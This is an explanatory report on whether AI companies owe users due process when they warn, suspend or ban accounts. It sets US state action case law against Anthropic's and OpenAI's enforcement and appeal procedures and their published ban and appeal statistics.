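# Due process for users of AI models: bans, restrictions and appeals at AI companies

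## Due process, the state action rule and the powers AI companies hold over users

Due process for users of AI models concerns the steps that AI companies take, or ought to take, when they warn, restrict or ban users. These companies are model providers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that give people and businesses access to a model they control through an app or a programming interface. Each provider publishes a usage policy that sets out what people may do with its models, and the provider itself decides who has broken it. Providers rely heavily on classifiers, which are automated systems that label messages or accounts as likely violations.

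When an AI company closes a user's account, it might owe that person a reason, a warning beforehand, or a chance to argue with someone who can reverse the decision. Under current American law, roughly speaking, it owes only what its contract and a few statutes require, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds the government and an AI company is not part of the government. People hold more than two positions on whether the law should stay that way.

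This report concerns decisions that AI companies make about their own customers. Much of the same vocabulary appears in debates about government agencies that use AI to help decide who gets welfare, parole or a visa. A person who loses out in those cases can invoke the Constitution directly, because a public body made the decision, and the argument is over how the software affected their chance of a fair hearing.

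### What a provider can do to a user

An AI company can restrict users without banning them. Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, lets the company "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access and block or modify what the model writes. According to ConductAtlas, a 2026 revision added warnings and throttling to the enforcement steps and opened verification programmes for people whose legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences would otherwise trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of help articles, lists identity verification and age assurance. The company also reports some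 cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 such reports in six months.

Most of these measures have a rough counterpart among the powers of a state.

| What the provider does | What happens to the user | Nearest state power |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or alters an answer | One request fails and the account survives | Refusal of a single permit |
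| Warns | The user learns that the company suspects a violation | A police caution |
| Throttles, or moves a request to a weaker model | Service continues in a reduced form | A restricted driving licence |
| Demands proof of identity or age | Access waits until the user shows papers | An identity check |
| Vets users before opening sensitive capabilities | Only approved people get the full model | A professional licence |
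| Suspends an account or puts it on hold | Access stops, in principle for a time | Suspension of a licence during an inquiry |
| Bans | The account ends | Revocation of a licence |
| Reports to police or a clearing house | Investigators receive the user's material | Referral for prosecution |

The likeness to state power is loose. A company cannot jail anyone, and a person banned by one provider can usually sign up with another, while a driver cannot get a licence from a rival state instead. Reporting a user to the police differs from the other powers because it involves the actual state. Anyone may call the police, but an AI company can hand over a transcript of everything the user typed, which few other people would have. Still, the comparison helps show what the law would require if an official did the same things. For example, a state must normally give notice and some opportunity for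 a hearing before it takes away a driving licence.

### What due process requires of a state

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the federal government, and the Fourteenth bars the states, from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Procedural due process concerns how officials reach a decision, regardless of the outcome. Courts first ask whether the person has a protected interest and, if so, what procedure the government must follow.

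The leading case on the first step is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught political science at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year appointment. The university told him it would not rehire him, and gave him no reason or hearing. Two lower courts sided with him, the first after weighing his interest in the job against the university's interest in acting summarily. The Supreme Court held that a court must look first at the nature of the interest and weigh only afterwards. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", not just a wish for it or a one-sided expectation. The entitlement must come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute, a contract or an established understanding. Roth's appointment ended on June 30, 1969, and nothing in it promised renewal, so the Court ruled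 against him.

*Roth* would be an obstacle for many AI users even if a state agency ran the service. A subscriber who has paid to the end of the month has a claim to that time, much as Roth had a claim to his job during his teaching year. A free user whose terms let the operator close any account at will is probably more like Roth after his contract ended, when he had no claim to the job. If the terms allowed closure only for listed violations, the user would be closer to a tenured professor, whom Wisconsin could dismiss only for cause and on written charges.

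The decision also left room for a claim based on liberty. When a government puts a person's "good name, reputation, honor, or integrity" at stake, it must give notice and a chance to refute the charge, and the same might hold if it shut someone out of a whole field of work. An accusation of making sexual images of children, passed to investigators, might well qualify, though a ban for spamming hardly would. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the majority defined the protected interests too narrowly, since losing a post can hurt a teacher's prospects for the rest of a career. The majority expressed no view on whether giving reasons or a hearing would be wise, and decided only that the Constitution did not require them.

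The fullest example of the second step is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. The city already had several safeguards. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should end. The city then sent a letter that gave the reasons and allowed the recipient seven days to ask a higher official for review, with a written statement in support. If that official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once. The recipient could later have a full hearing and recover the money if he won.

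The justices found this inadequate, because a person with no other income could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing had to come before payments stopped. They did not ask for a trial, but they required

- timely notice that details the reasons;
- a chance to present evidence and argument orally, and to question adverse witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer, at the recipient's own expense;
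- a decision that rests only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, with a short statement of reasons;
- an impartial decision-maker, who took no part in the determination under review.

The justices in *Goldberg* thought written appeals were inadequate because many welfare recipients could not write effectively and a written statement cannot adapt to whatever is troubling the official. Online services usually take appeals through a form, which fits poorly with this reasoning. Anthropic's form also opens only after the ban has taken effect. But *Goldberg* is among the more demanding due process rulings. The justices said that a blacklisted contractor or a dismissed civil servant is not in as desperate a position while waiting for a decision, and most people who lose an AI account are surely closer to the contractor. In 1976 the Court adopted a general balancing test for deciding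 how much process a given loss requires.

### Why the guarantee stops at government

None of this protects anyone against a private company, because the Fourteenth Amendment's prohibitions begin "No State shall". Under the state action doctrine, only government conduct can violate such guarantees. *State Action and the Public/Private Distinction*, a 2010 survey in the Harvard Law Review, traces the doctrine to the Civil Rights Cases of 1883 and describes how it later changed. In the mid-twentieth century the Supreme Court extended it to cover a private restaurant that leased space in a public parking garage, and state courts that enforced racist covenants between homeowners. The Court later narrowed the doctrine. Scholars have criticized the result for decades, and one description of it, "a conceptual disaster area", is still used.

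Defenders of the state action rule argue from the Constitution's text, which consists overwhelmingly of rules about government, as BeVier and Harrison (2010) point out in *The State Action Principle and Its Critics*. The ban on slavery is the one exception, according to *State Action Doctrine*, an encyclopedia-style summary from the University of Richmond, which adds that a government can control private people well enough through ordinary statutes. Defenders also argue that the rule protects freedom. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a private nonprofit was not a state actor when it suspended two film-makers from New York's public access television channels. The majority reasoned that if opening a space to other people's speech made its owner a state actor, a grocery store with a notice board or a comedy club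 with an open-mic night would have to admit all comers or close the space.

Private bodies do sometimes count as the state. The federal appeals court for the western United States, whose territory includes the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic and OpenAI, set out the method in the Ninth Circuit's *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). The harm must first come from a rule or privilege that the state created. The private body must then qualify as a state actor, and courts have several tests for that:

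- Public function: the body exercises a power that government has traditionally and exclusively held.
- Compulsion: government orders or coerces the act, or encourages it so heavily that the choice counts as its own.
- Joint action: the body willingly takes part with officials in the conduct at issue.
- Entwinement: public officials and institutions pervade the body to the point where the two largely overlap.

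The Ninth Circuit's fourth test is whether there is a "close nexus" between the government and the challenged act, and Delfino, in *Silencing the Administrative State* (2024), treats entwinement as one version of it. The standard example is *Brentwood Academy* (2001), in which a nominally private athletic association had put a Tennessee school's sports programme on probation for four years and fined it $3,000. Public schools made up 84% of the association's members and their officials ran it, so the U.S. Supreme Court held it to constitutional standards. Reformers can use the Court's concession that attribution to the state is "a matter of normative judgment", with no single fact necessary in every case.

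Constitutional claims have not helped people who lose social media accounts, the group most like AI users that has a long record in court. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., lost its donation button on Facebook, which had brought in more than $40,000 in 2019. Meta also disabled the function that let the group dispute its decisions, and had not restored it by the time of the ruling. The group sued under the First and Fifth Amendments. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims because Meta had enforced its own policy, not a federal rule. Judge Collins dissented in part, and would have let the group pursue an order against Meta because of the company's dealings with officials over vaccine posts. In an earlier case, the court had rejected a suspended Twitter user's claim even though a California official had flagged one of his tweets to the company.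 In July 2026, the court applied the state action rule again in *Fletcher v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a short ruling without precedential force. The plaintiff, who had lost his Facebook account and sued without a lawyer, alleged government coercion but could not point to any instance of it.

So the resemblances in the table above carry little legal weight by themselves. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about a city official's Facebook page, the Supreme Court wrote that "Private action – no matter how 'official' it looks – lacks the necessary lineage" (quoted in JD Supra).

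### Four answers

One response is to welcome all this. On this view, a provider may exclude whom it likes, as a shop or a magazine may, and a user who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor. Recent case law favours this position. According to *The Supreme Court's Recent Rulings Buttress Platforms' Wins Over Robert F. Kennedy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, three Supreme Court decisions of 2024 shield social media companies that drop users or posts. It is less clear how far these decisions protect AI companies. A platform that removes a post is choosing what to publish, whereas a provider that cuts off a programmer's access for suspected hacking looks more like a supplier refusing a customer. The case for letting providers exclude users freely also weakens as the number of comparable models shrinks.

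Others want the Constitution to apply to private bodies with this much power. *Is the State Action Doctrine Our Law?*, by a 2023 law graduate of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Constitution never required a clean line between state and private conduct, and that courts should look at the kind of wrong and the social setting in which it occurred. Its leading example is racial discrimination, and the reasoning would need further argument to cover a mistaken account ban. Jed Rubenfeld of Yale Law School, who argued the Children's Health Defense appeal, has also pressed for a wider definition of state action, in the context of campus sexual-assault investigations. But a provider that counted as the state would presumably be bound by the First Amendment as well as by due process, and might then have trouble refusing requests that are repugnant but lawful.

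A third group wants the same protections to come from statute or from the private law of contract and associations. The majority in *Halleck* left room for this, noting that the television nonprofit might still be liable under state law or its contracts. The law professor Huhn argues in the *Hofstra Law Review* that the purpose of the state action doctrine is to leave people free to decide democratically what private bodies owe one another. *Private Institutions, Social Responsibility, and the State Action Doctrine*, a reply to Rubenfeld, makes the practical argument that legislators can fit a rule to its setting, while constitutional interpretation changes slowly and the Constitution is notoriously hard to amend. Statutory protection depends on whether legislators act and whether their laws survive the companies' constitutional objections. Contracts offer weak protection when the company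 drafts them and reserves the right to close accounts.

The last position is that individual hearings may be the wrong tool, whoever imposes them. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, and nobody could hold a *Goldberg* hearing for each. Appeals also correct errors only for people who file them, not for those who give up or never understand what happened. On this view, it would be better for outsiders to audit the classifiers and review teams, sample their decisions and publish the error rates. The objection is that audits measure overall error rates without helping the individuals affected. If an audit found that a classifier was wrong once in a thousand bans, the company might retrain it, but the person wrongly banned would still have no account and no way to contest the ban.

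## How Anthropic bans accounts and hears appeals

Anthropic bans accounts first and then reviews the cases of users who appeal. It has published most of the steps in this process. For example, a freelance security tester might pay for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and use it to look for weaknesses in a client's website. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows this only with the website owner's consent. The tester has a signed letter of consent, but it is in their email and never appears in the chat.

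### From a flagged message to an appeal

The first sign of trouble is likely to be a refused answer. Anthropic's safeguards block some outputs in real time, and the company tells users that a block does not by itself mean they broke a rule. A security tester who is repeatedly blocked can apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic may then warn users if it believes their prompts violate the policy, and anyone who thinks the warning is a mistake can write to a support address. For business customers who use Claude through the API, warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. The policy also covers the end users of products that other companies build on Claude, so a start-up could presumably be warned about things its own customers typed.

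However, Anthropic does not have to warn anyone first. If it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy, it may use any of its enforcement powers, including a ban. On its transparency page, Anthropic says it uses the same powers when it learns that a user has broken the rules, which suggests a higher standard. The difference matters to the tester because, under the first wording, Anthropic could ban an innocent person over messages about breaking into a website without violating its own terms.

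Anthropic's help page lists repeated violations of the usage policy among the reasons for a ban, along with breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can no longer use Claude, but they can still log in to a restricted screen that links to the appeal form, and they cannot reach the form any other way. The Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems, then looks into why the company closed the account. *Goldberg* required a decision-maker who took no part in the decision under review. A large team could meet that requirement by giving each appeal to someone who was not involved in the ban, but Anthropic does not promise to do so. It also sets no deadline for answering appeals, and its help page warns that replies are taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

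The ban stays in force while the tester waits. At least on paper, it applies to the person and not just the account. Opening a second account to get around it is a further violation, and so is giving a banned person access, as a colleague would by lending the tester a login. Any banned user can delete the account or export its contents from the same screen without contacting the company, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Such a restriction could hurt the tester badly, since the chats that look most like hacking are the ones that hold the client's work.

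Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold for unusual activity see a "Request a review" button when they log in, but the company does not commit to telling them what the activity was.

### A new offence

How fair this process is depends partly on whether users can tell what the rules forbid. Most of Anthropic's rules concern familiar harms such as malware, fraud and harassment. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced on October 8 a revised policy that would take effect on November 12. Most of the changes clarified existing rules, but a new rule with little precedent prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It appears in the same list as the bans on promoting suicide, sharing intimate images without consent and bullying people.

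*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic said the rule was for extreme cases in which users "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". The company exempted ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Its reason for the rule is that it is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic has not explained how it will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty.

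The exemptions help a good deal, but Anthropic put them in the announcement and left them out of the policy. Elsewhere the policy does include exceptions, such as the one for authorised security research in the section on hacking. Someone who reads only the policy next year will have to guess what "needless" covers. A novelist who spends a week on a torture scene, with Claude playing the victim, has a purpose, but a classifier might not detect it. A hobbyist who insults the model for hours to see whether its answers get worse is doing a kind of testing, with no laboratory to vouch for it. American courts strike down criminal statutes that leave ordinary people guessing about what they forbid, but they don't apply that test to a private company's rules.

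How much the vagueness matters depends on the penalty. Since August 2025 Claude has been able to end an abusive conversation, and Kimmins reports that this remains the main way of enforcing the rule. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the rule does not mention banning users, but the policy's general enforcement clause covers every rule, so Anthropic can also suspend or terminate accounts for breaking this one. Ending one chat does the user little harm and probably needs no procedure, even though the model that receives the abuse also makes the decision. A ban for cruelty would require much more, starting with showing the user the messages at issue and explaining why the company thought them needlessly cruel.

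### Four half-years of figures

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and has published a count for every half-year since. The first three number columns in the table are Anthropic's figures. The percentages are calculated from them and are approximate because Anthropic rounds its totals.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
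|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The last column doesn't show that Anthropic's error rate is well under 1%, because about 11 million of the accounts banned in the first half of 2026 produced no appeal. Some of their owners knew they had broken a rule, some probably had a good case but never made it, and some accounts had no real owner. The usage policy forbids automated sign-ups and the use of several accounts to avoid detection, which suggests that Anthropic sees plenty of both. One spammer with 500 accounts would add 500 to the total. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 11 million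 bans were wrongful. If none were, the total number of wrongful bans could be as low as 42,000. If the users who didn't appeal were in the right as often as those who did, it would be about 1.2 million.

Even the 42,000 is only a rough guide to how many bans were mistaken, because Anthropic might lift the ban on someone who did break a rule, and a reviewer might uphold a ban that was wrong.

Anthropic also does not break the bans down by cause. Someone banned for signing up from the wrong country counts the same as someone banned for asking for help with a nerve agent, although a mistaken ban would mean something very different in the two cases. The only related figure is the 15,079 reports to the child-abuse clearing house, which would make up about 0.1% of the total even if each had led to a ban.

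### Why did bans rise eightfold?

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, and overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic has not explained these increases, so what follows is guesswork, though the figures rule out some explanations.

A change in how the company describes what it counts cannot explain the jump after late 2025. Anthropic (2025) described enforcement in terms of the usage policy alone, and Anthropic (2026) added the consumer and commercial terms of service and the policy on supported regions. But the figure of 1.45 million for late 2025 already came with the broader description.

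A surge in throwaway accounts probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because the appeal rate held at about 3.5%. If the extra ten million had mostly been bots whose operators never appeal, the number of appeals should have stayed near 52,000 and the rate should have fallen sharply. The operators may have automated their appeals too, but the simpler reading is that a good share of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back. Growth in the number of customers surely explains part of the increase, but to explain all of it, the customer base would have had to grow nearly eightfold in half a year.

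The success rate of appeals is harder to interpret. At the late-2025 rate, 398,000 appeals would have restored about 13,000 accounts, but Anthropic restored 42,000. Its detection may have become less accurate as it expanded, or a single faulty classifier may have banned thousands of people whose accounts reviewers then restored together. Or the bans may have been no worse than before and the reviewers more careful, in which case the earlier rates of 3% or 4% look too low and some of the people who lost appeals in 2025 should have won. A breakdown by cause and month would help considerably to settle the question, and Anthropic could publish one without revealing how its classifiers work.

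Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 370 hours a day, or 46 people on eight-hour shifts. The number of bans rules out a hearing before each one, but it is a weak argument against having a person read each appeal carefully.

### What users complain about

The student-led campaign No AI Lockout began after Anthropic banned a founder's father, a paying subscriber in California. According to the campaign, the notice mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but no particular rule, message or piece of evidence. He appealed through a form and sent several follow-up emails over three to four weeks without hearing from a person. Anthropic's final reply was that it "cannot reinstate your account at this time due to a violation" of the usage policy, again without naming the rule.

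This is one side of one dispute, and the campaign does not show what the father had typed. But the complaint about reasons does not depend on whether he was innocent. Users need to know the charge to answer it, whether they broke the rules or someone else hijacked their account.

The campaign also says he could not view or export old conversations, although Anthropic's help page offers exports to all banned users. The company may have added the option after his ban, or restricted his data because of the suspected violation.

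No AI Lockout asks every AI company for clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, data export and a way to regain access. This is less protection than *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients, since it includes neither an oral hearing nor a decision before access ends. The campaign also argues that a public post can sometimes make a company review a case again, which doesn't help people without an audience.

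### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI gives similar grounds for closing an account and adds a few others. It may deactivate the account of someone who ignores warnings for a specified time or fails to complete an identity or age check, which customers in Italy have 60 days to finish. It may also temporarily suspend an account that looks hijacked, to protect the user.

According to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023), OpenAI's terms have offered appeals since November 14, 2023. The appeal form is easier to reach than Anthropic's. Users follow a link in the notification email, or fill in a public form if they can't access that email. Those who never received a notice can ask through the help centre's chat. The appeal should include account identifiers and any relevant context. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets itself no deadline and does not promise to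 show users the messages that led to the decision, so they may have to guess which context is relevant.

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a status monitor's copy of OpenAI's updates, shows that the company first reported at 1:26 pm on June 5 that it was investigating trouble with account access. Nearly two hours later, it acknowledged the incorrect suspensions and attributed them to "an issue". It declared the affected services recovered at 4:09 pm but was still finding more affected users five hours later. By its last update the next morning, about 17 hours after the first, it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners about subscriptions and credits. OpenAI did not disclose in these updates how many users were affected or what the fault was.

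OpenAI caught this error itself and reversed it in bulk, so most of the people affected did not need to appeal. Appealing may have harmed some users. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a user in the Baltic states described appealing at once, hours before most Americans were awake, and receiving what looked like an automatic rejection. The user wrote that OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had waited, while those who had already lost an appeal stayed banned. Support replied by email that it was "unable to override or manually re-review" a final decision, and that this was understandably frustrating if the review came before a broader fix.

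On the forum, OpenAI's support said instead that it had banned this user a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed the appeal by hand. The user remembered being banned "probably on Thursday", and June 5 was a Friday, so the company's dates are plausible. But OpenAI had treated a premature review as a real possibility in its earlier email, and an outsider can't tell which reply is right. In both replies, support said it could not reopen the case. Courts also give up some accuracy for finality, but they usually leave a narrow route for a losing party who finds new evidence. Here the new evidence would have been OpenAI's admission that its systems had been suspending people by mistake.

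More complaints followed a few weeks later. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years described being suspended on June 25, four days after renewing, and receiving automated replies that upheld the suspension without giving a reason. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) reports that another user had appealed and was still waiting for an answer. IsDown's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records a fault at OpenAI that day, lasting about ten hours, in which some people lost their subscriptions. But a cancelled subscription is not a ban, and OpenAI's notice did not mention wrongful suspensions, so these two users may have had a different problem.

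Forum posts are poor evidence of how often companies get bans wrong. People who broke the rules also claim to be innocent, and people who got their accounts back within an hour have little reason to post. The posts are better evidence of how companies communicate, especially when the company's reply is visible. Anthropic's final reply to the campaign's founding family did not cite a rule, and OpenAI's support confirmed publicly that it could not revisit a final decision.

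### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to an outside measure of whether these complaints are typical. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled it since 2023. It scores AI developers on 100 items, with a point for each one they disclose. The first two editions, in 2023 and 2024, included items on whether companies justify enforcement to users and let them appeal.

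*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept five items on usage policies but replaced the questions about justification and appeals with ones about the frequency of enforcement and differences between regions, so there are no 2025 scores for justification or appeals. One item now covers the methods a company uses to enforce its policy, and another covers whether it publishes enforcement statistics. Anthropic's half-yearly totals would probably earn the point for statistics, which a company can get without telling banned users which rule they broke.

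The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) fell from 58 to 41 out of 100, partly because the researchers made several items harder. OpenAI lost 14 points. Anthropic lost five and did not submit its own report, so the researchers gathered its public information themselves. They found only two items on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not (rewards for finding bugs, and how long the company keeps data), so Anthropic scored at least as well as OpenAI on enforcement. The 2025 index could not take into account the scale of the bans both companies have made since. Anthropic also publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers some features of its app.

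## Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison and the public-function test

The closest Supreme Court precedent to a ban by an AI company is *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a case about an electricity shutoff. Metropolitan Edison, a private company with a state certificate to supply York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power in October 1971 without notice or a hearing, and she sued it for denying her due process. The justices held, six to three, that the company was not a state actor, so the Constitution did not govern how it treated her.

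*Jackson* is a main source of the public-function test, including its requirement that a power be both traditionally and exclusively the government's. Supplying a city with electricity failed that test, so supplying people with a chatbot is unlikely to pass it, though there is a respectable argument that it does.

### A customer without power

Jackson may well have been in the wrong. According to Lexplug's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, a study brief, Metropolitan Edison closed her account for non-payment in September 1970. Service then continued in the name of James Dodson, who also lived there, until he moved out in August 1971. Nobody paid after he left, and Jackson said she had received no bills, according to Casebriefs' *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, another brief. Company employees visited several times to ask where Dodson was and to check the meter. Jackson then asked for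 an account in the name of her 12-year-old son, and four days later the company cut off the power. The company also accused her of tampering with the meter, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, a textbook extract that reprints the main opinions.

Jackson might have lost at a hearing, but she was asking for the hearing itself and a chance to pay whatever she owed. A banned AI user who asks which message broke which rule is in much the same position, whether or not the ban was correct.

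Her lawyers gave several reasons for treating the company as part of the state. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, rejected them separately:

- Pennsylvania regulated the company heavily. Rehnquist wrote that even detailed regulation does not turn a business into the state. There had to be a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the particular act, which here was the disconnection.
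- The company had at least a partial monopoly. He saw no real connection between the monopoly and the way it had cut her off.
- Electricity is essential. But state law required the utility to supply it and put no such duty on the state itself, so the company was not exercising a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". Running elections, a company town or a city park would have been different.
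- A utility is a business "affected with the public interest". So, Rehnquist replied, are doctors, lawyers and a grocer who sells a quart of milk.
- The state utility commission had accepted the company's terms, which allowed disconnection for non-payment. It had never examined that clause, and he thought permitting a practice was different from ordering it.

Little of this helps an AI user. Anthropic and OpenAI have competitors, hold no state certificate granting them a territory, and do not file their usage policies with a commission for approval, so their customers would be making Jackson's arguments with weaker facts.

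Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the majority should have weighed the factors together instead of dismissing them one by one. He agreed that a grocer is not a state actor, but noted that Metropolitan Edison was the only electricity supplier in the city, that it operated under close state supervision, and that a home without power soon becomes unlivable. Justice Marshall, also dissenting, said the reason for leaving private bodies alone is that people benefit from individual choice and variety. He could not see how either was at stake "when the private company is the only electric company in town". He added that the majority's reasoning would seem to let the company refuse black customers or welfare recipients, and he did not believe the Court would accept that.

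An encyclopedia entry, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, treats the ruling as the one that halted the mid-century expansion of state action.

### When the city owns the utility

Less than four years later, the Court heard a similar complaint about a city-owned utility. Willie and Mary Craft had moved into a former duplex in Memphis that had two sets of gas and electric meters. They received two bills a month, one addressed to Willie S. Craft and the other to Willie C. Craft. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did it badly and the double bills continued. The utility disconnected them five times. Mary Craft missed work to go to its offices, where nobody could explain the second bill or tell her who had authority to correct it.

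In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Crafts, again by six votes to three. It found that they had a property interest in their utility service, because Tennessee law allowed a utility to disconnect customers only for good cause and protected those who disputed a bill in good faith. It then applied its 1976 balancing test, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. The Court reasoned that losing water or heating even briefly can endanger health, and that the risk of error was "not insubstantial", partly because the utility had to rely on computers. In New York, about 16% of the complaints that state regulators investigated had led to an adjustment in the customer's favour.

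The justices required fairly little of the city. Its notices had to tell customers how to dispute a bill, and before disconnection a customer had to be able to meet, briefly and informally, with an employee who had the power to fix a mistake. The Court left open whether customers were also entitled to an impartial decision-maker and a written decision, saying that the answer would depend partly on the number of complaints. Memphis had dealt with 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973, which the majority evidently did not consider too many for informal meetings. The city argued that customers could already go to court, but the majority answered that most of these disputes were over sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Justice Stevens, in a dissent joined by two others, thought the ruling trivialised due process, since a homeowner hardly needs instructions for complaining about a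 bill.

Memphis Light originally asked the Court to decide whether its disconnections were state action, but then dropped the point. It was a division of the city, and the city council appointed its board. Tennessee's public service commission did not regulate it, because municipal utilities were exempt, while Pennsylvania's commission supervised Metropolitan Edison in detail. The Constitution therefore required Memphis Light to give its customers notice and a meeting, but required nothing of Metropolitan Edison, even though the state regulated it more heavily.

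Jackson might have lost even against a city. She had not clearly disputed a particular bill, and a court would have had to decide whether Pennsylvania law gave her any entitlement to service. But the court would at least have had to consider her claim, and most people banned by an AI company would like to get that far. A classifier's mistaken flag resembles the Crafts' double bill in some ways, but a person can live without a chatbot more easily than without water, and users whose accounts the provider may close at will would face the same obstacle as Roth.

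### From a company town to YouTube

The Supreme Court had once taken a much wider view of what a private owner could owe the public. Chickasaw, Alabama, a suburb of Mobile, belonged entirely to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. The majority in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) described it as like any other American town apart from its ownership, with houses, streets, sewers, a block of shops and a sheriff's deputy whom the company paid to act as the policeman. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to stop handing out religious literature there, and the state convicted her of trespass. The Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Marsh v. Alabama*.

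Alabama had argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Black replied that "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", in a passage that people suing technology companies still rely on. The more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, he wrote, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own. That principle could cover many businesses, but Alabama itself prosecuted Marsh, whereas the state is not involved in the same way when a company closes an account.

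In 1968 the justices read *Marsh* broadly, applying it to union pickets at a shopping centre. But in *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972) they held that a shopping centre does not become public by inviting people in, and that the owner of Chickasaw had been different because it was performing "the full spectrum of municipal powers". In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), another case about pickets at a shopping centre, they overruled the 1968 decision. Haygood (2022) traces this retreat case by case in *Traditionally Exclusive Limitations in the Digital Era*. Since *Hudgens*, *Marsh* has applied only to owners who run something very like a whole town.

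The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Flagg Bros., Inc. v. Brooks* (1978), which came two weeks after *Memphis Light*, depended largely on the word "exclusively". Brooks and her family had been evicted from their apartment, and a storage company held their belongings. When she did not pay the storage charges, the company threatened to sell the goods, as a New York statute allowed. The owners objected that nobody had offered them a hearing before an official or a judge, as Brest explains in *State Action and Liberal Theory*. Although courts settle debt disputes, the majority held that doing so was not an exclusive power of the state, because debtors and creditors had other ways to settle them, and that New York had merely acquiesced in the sale.

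Banning an AI user, like the sale in *Flagg Bros.*, is a private decision that a company carries out itself. If selling someone's furniture without a hearing is not state action, closing their account probably isn't either.

The Supreme Court again found no state action in two 1982 cases, Rendell-Baker v. Kohn and Blum v. Yaretsky. The first involved a private school that used public money to teach students the ordinary public schools could not serve, and the second involved nursing homes. The Court accepted that the schooling was a public function, but government had never been its only provider.

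By 2019, when *Halleck* was decided, the accepted public functions included little beyond elections and company towns. The case concerned two film-makers suspended from New York's public access television channels. They seemed to have an unusually good case, since state law required the channels, obliged the operator to take programmes on a first-come, first-served basis, and let the city choose the operator. They argued that the channels were a public forum, meaning a space that government has opened for speech, and that running one is a government function. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the majority held that only a state actor can open a public forum, so the film-makers had to show state action before they could call the channels one. The city's choice of operator did not help them either, because a public contract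 or licence makes a company a state actor only if the job itself is traditionally and exclusively governmental.

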